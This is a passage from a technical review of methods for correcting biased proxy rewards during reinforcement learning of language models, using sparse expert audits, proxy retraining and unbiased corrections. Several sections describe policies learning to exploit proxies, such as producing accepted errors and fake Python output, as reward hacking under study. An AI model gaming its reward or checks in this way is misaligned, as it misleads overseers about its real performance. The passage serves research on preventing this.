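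The method also scored highest when Frankel and colleagues trained all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model. With Direct Preference Optimization, its accuracy on new preference pairs was 72% with 5% human labels, compared with 69% for PP-SSL. With GRPO on grade-school mathematics, its accuracy was 72.1% with 5% of prompts verified and 75.2% with 30%, and PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 points lower.

The methods of Xia and colleagues remove the estimated bias completely. In tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, they performed nearly as well as training on all the available clean labels. One of the methods also reaches the theoretical limit for statistical precision, but only when it estimates how often people prefer a fixed policy's responses. Xia and colleagues do not extend that claim to training a policy, where the estimate changes what the policy produces next.

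### Bias accumulates over many steps

A rule that minimizes the error of each step treats bias and noise alike, but over many steps noise partly cancels while a constant bias remains. In the running example with a = 0.31, a single biased estimate of the average reward has a squared error of about 0.0018, compared with at least 0.0057 for an unbiased estimate. Averaging over T steps divides the unbiased estimate's squared error by T, but the biased estimate keeps a squared bias of about 0.0012 however many steps are averaged. The unbiased average is therefore more accurate from the fifth step on.

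Errors that average to zero can still harm training, because a large step can damage the policy before later steps cancel it, and the policy then generates different data. This plausibly explains why the unbiased corrections lost accuracy in Countdown-Code even though their target was good. Lowering the learning rate would reduce such damage but slow training.

Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee retains a bias term whenever a stays below 1. They describe a variant that gradually removes this bias but requires storing one more vector the size of the model's parameters. The variant could allow bias early in a run, which may be the wrong time for spot-checks because a rare trick can spread while the correction is weak.

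### Spending expert time on a better proxy

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used expert verdicts to retrain the proxy instead of correcting individual rewards. The policy trains against the proxy for a while, an expert comments on the policy's latest outputs, and the proxy learns from those comments before training continues.

The tests used short stories by Qwen3-8B and plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger Claude model provided the expert scores. Each method was judged by how much of the improvement from training directly on those scores it recovered.

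| Model and method | Improvement recovered | Reduction in expert verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, comments in the proxy's prompt | Up to 35% | About 50 times |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned proxy | About 80% | Up to 20 times |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned proxy with more verdicts | 100% | 3 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, comments in the proxy's prompt | About 35% | About 30 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, fine-tuned proxy | 100% | 10 times |

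The original proxies recovered 8% for Qwen and 39% for Haiku when Ye and Benton used expert checks to choose the stopping point. Putting comments in the prompt therefore gave Haiku no advantage over the original proxy.

Written feedback made the proxy harder to exploit. When a Qwen proxy learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. The policy took much longer to start exploiting a proxy trained on the same amount of full written feedback. For the methods that changed only the prompt, choosing outputs on which the proxy disagreed with itself or with the expert worked no better than choosing at random.

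Retraining does not make the update unbiased, because the policy still trains on the proxy's remaining mistakes. Agreement between proxy and expert scores can also be misleading, since the expert reward fell in some later rounds while the two were still positively correlated. Ye and Benton ran each method on two tasks with only one or two seeds, and did not compare retraining with unbiased corrections.

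The two approaches can work together. Experts' comments from earlier steps can improve the proxy, and new random audits can then correct its remaining errors with less noise. Wang's small-scale arithmetic experiment supports this combination, since learning was fastest when the proxy was recalibrated on earlier checks.

### The case for keeping the average right

The main objection to accepting bias is that the policy can learn to exploit it. Suppose an accepted error earns 0.69, as it would with a = 0.31. A correct answer still earns more, but on problems the model cannot solve, getting an error accepted earns more than an honest failure, which earns 0. On these problems, where expert checking matters most, the policy then has a steady incentive to produce errors that will be accepted.

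Moya and colleagues show how such an incentive can strengthen itself. They analyze training on an uncorrected proxy and find that two forces increase accepted errors, one of which is proportional to the errors' current share of accepted outputs. As these errors become more common, they contribute more to the gradient and push the policy further toward errors. A partly corrected reward should weaken this loop but may not stop it.

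The simulations also show why early results can mislead. When errors initially made up 10% of accepted outputs, correctness improved throughout the recorded run. At 50%, it fell from the start. At 30%, it rose and then fell, so a short run would have shown only the improvement.

The 500-step experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also show that a low error rate at the start does not mean a bias is safe. In one arithmetic setting, the proxy accepted answers that were close to correct, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. Accepting approximate answers on only one side of the correct value led to worse results, even though fewer wrong answers qualified.

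The same experiments tested using the true reward on only some steps. Using it on one step in ten mostly repaired runs that had stopped improving, but only slowed a collapse in which the model learned to write fake Python output. Using it on every second step prevented the collapse. The true rewards were unscaled, so when they were used on one step in ten, a wrong answer with fake output still earned 0.9 on average. Scaling the correction by 10 would have brought that average to 0, but the experiments did not test this.

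Small biases do not always grow. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, phrases that were rare at the start and usually accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear even though the proxy rewarded them. Low-pass audits also suppressed the known tricks in both of Li and colleagues' environments when the budget was large enough. A biased method can work if, from the start, its correction outweighs the reward for errors. It is hard to know in advance whether it will, particularly for a trick the policy has not yet used.

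Li and colleagues state that they did not test whether errors return after longer training or in larger models. Their expert was also cheap and reliable. A real expert might have blind spots that the policy could learn to exploit under any of these methods, biased or not. A more decisive comparison would run for several hundred steps and audit a few percent of outputs. It would include unbiased corrections with well-chosen audit probabilities and without the clipping that distorts them. It should also include a trick that appears only after training has begun, because every method here had plenty of errors to find from the first step.
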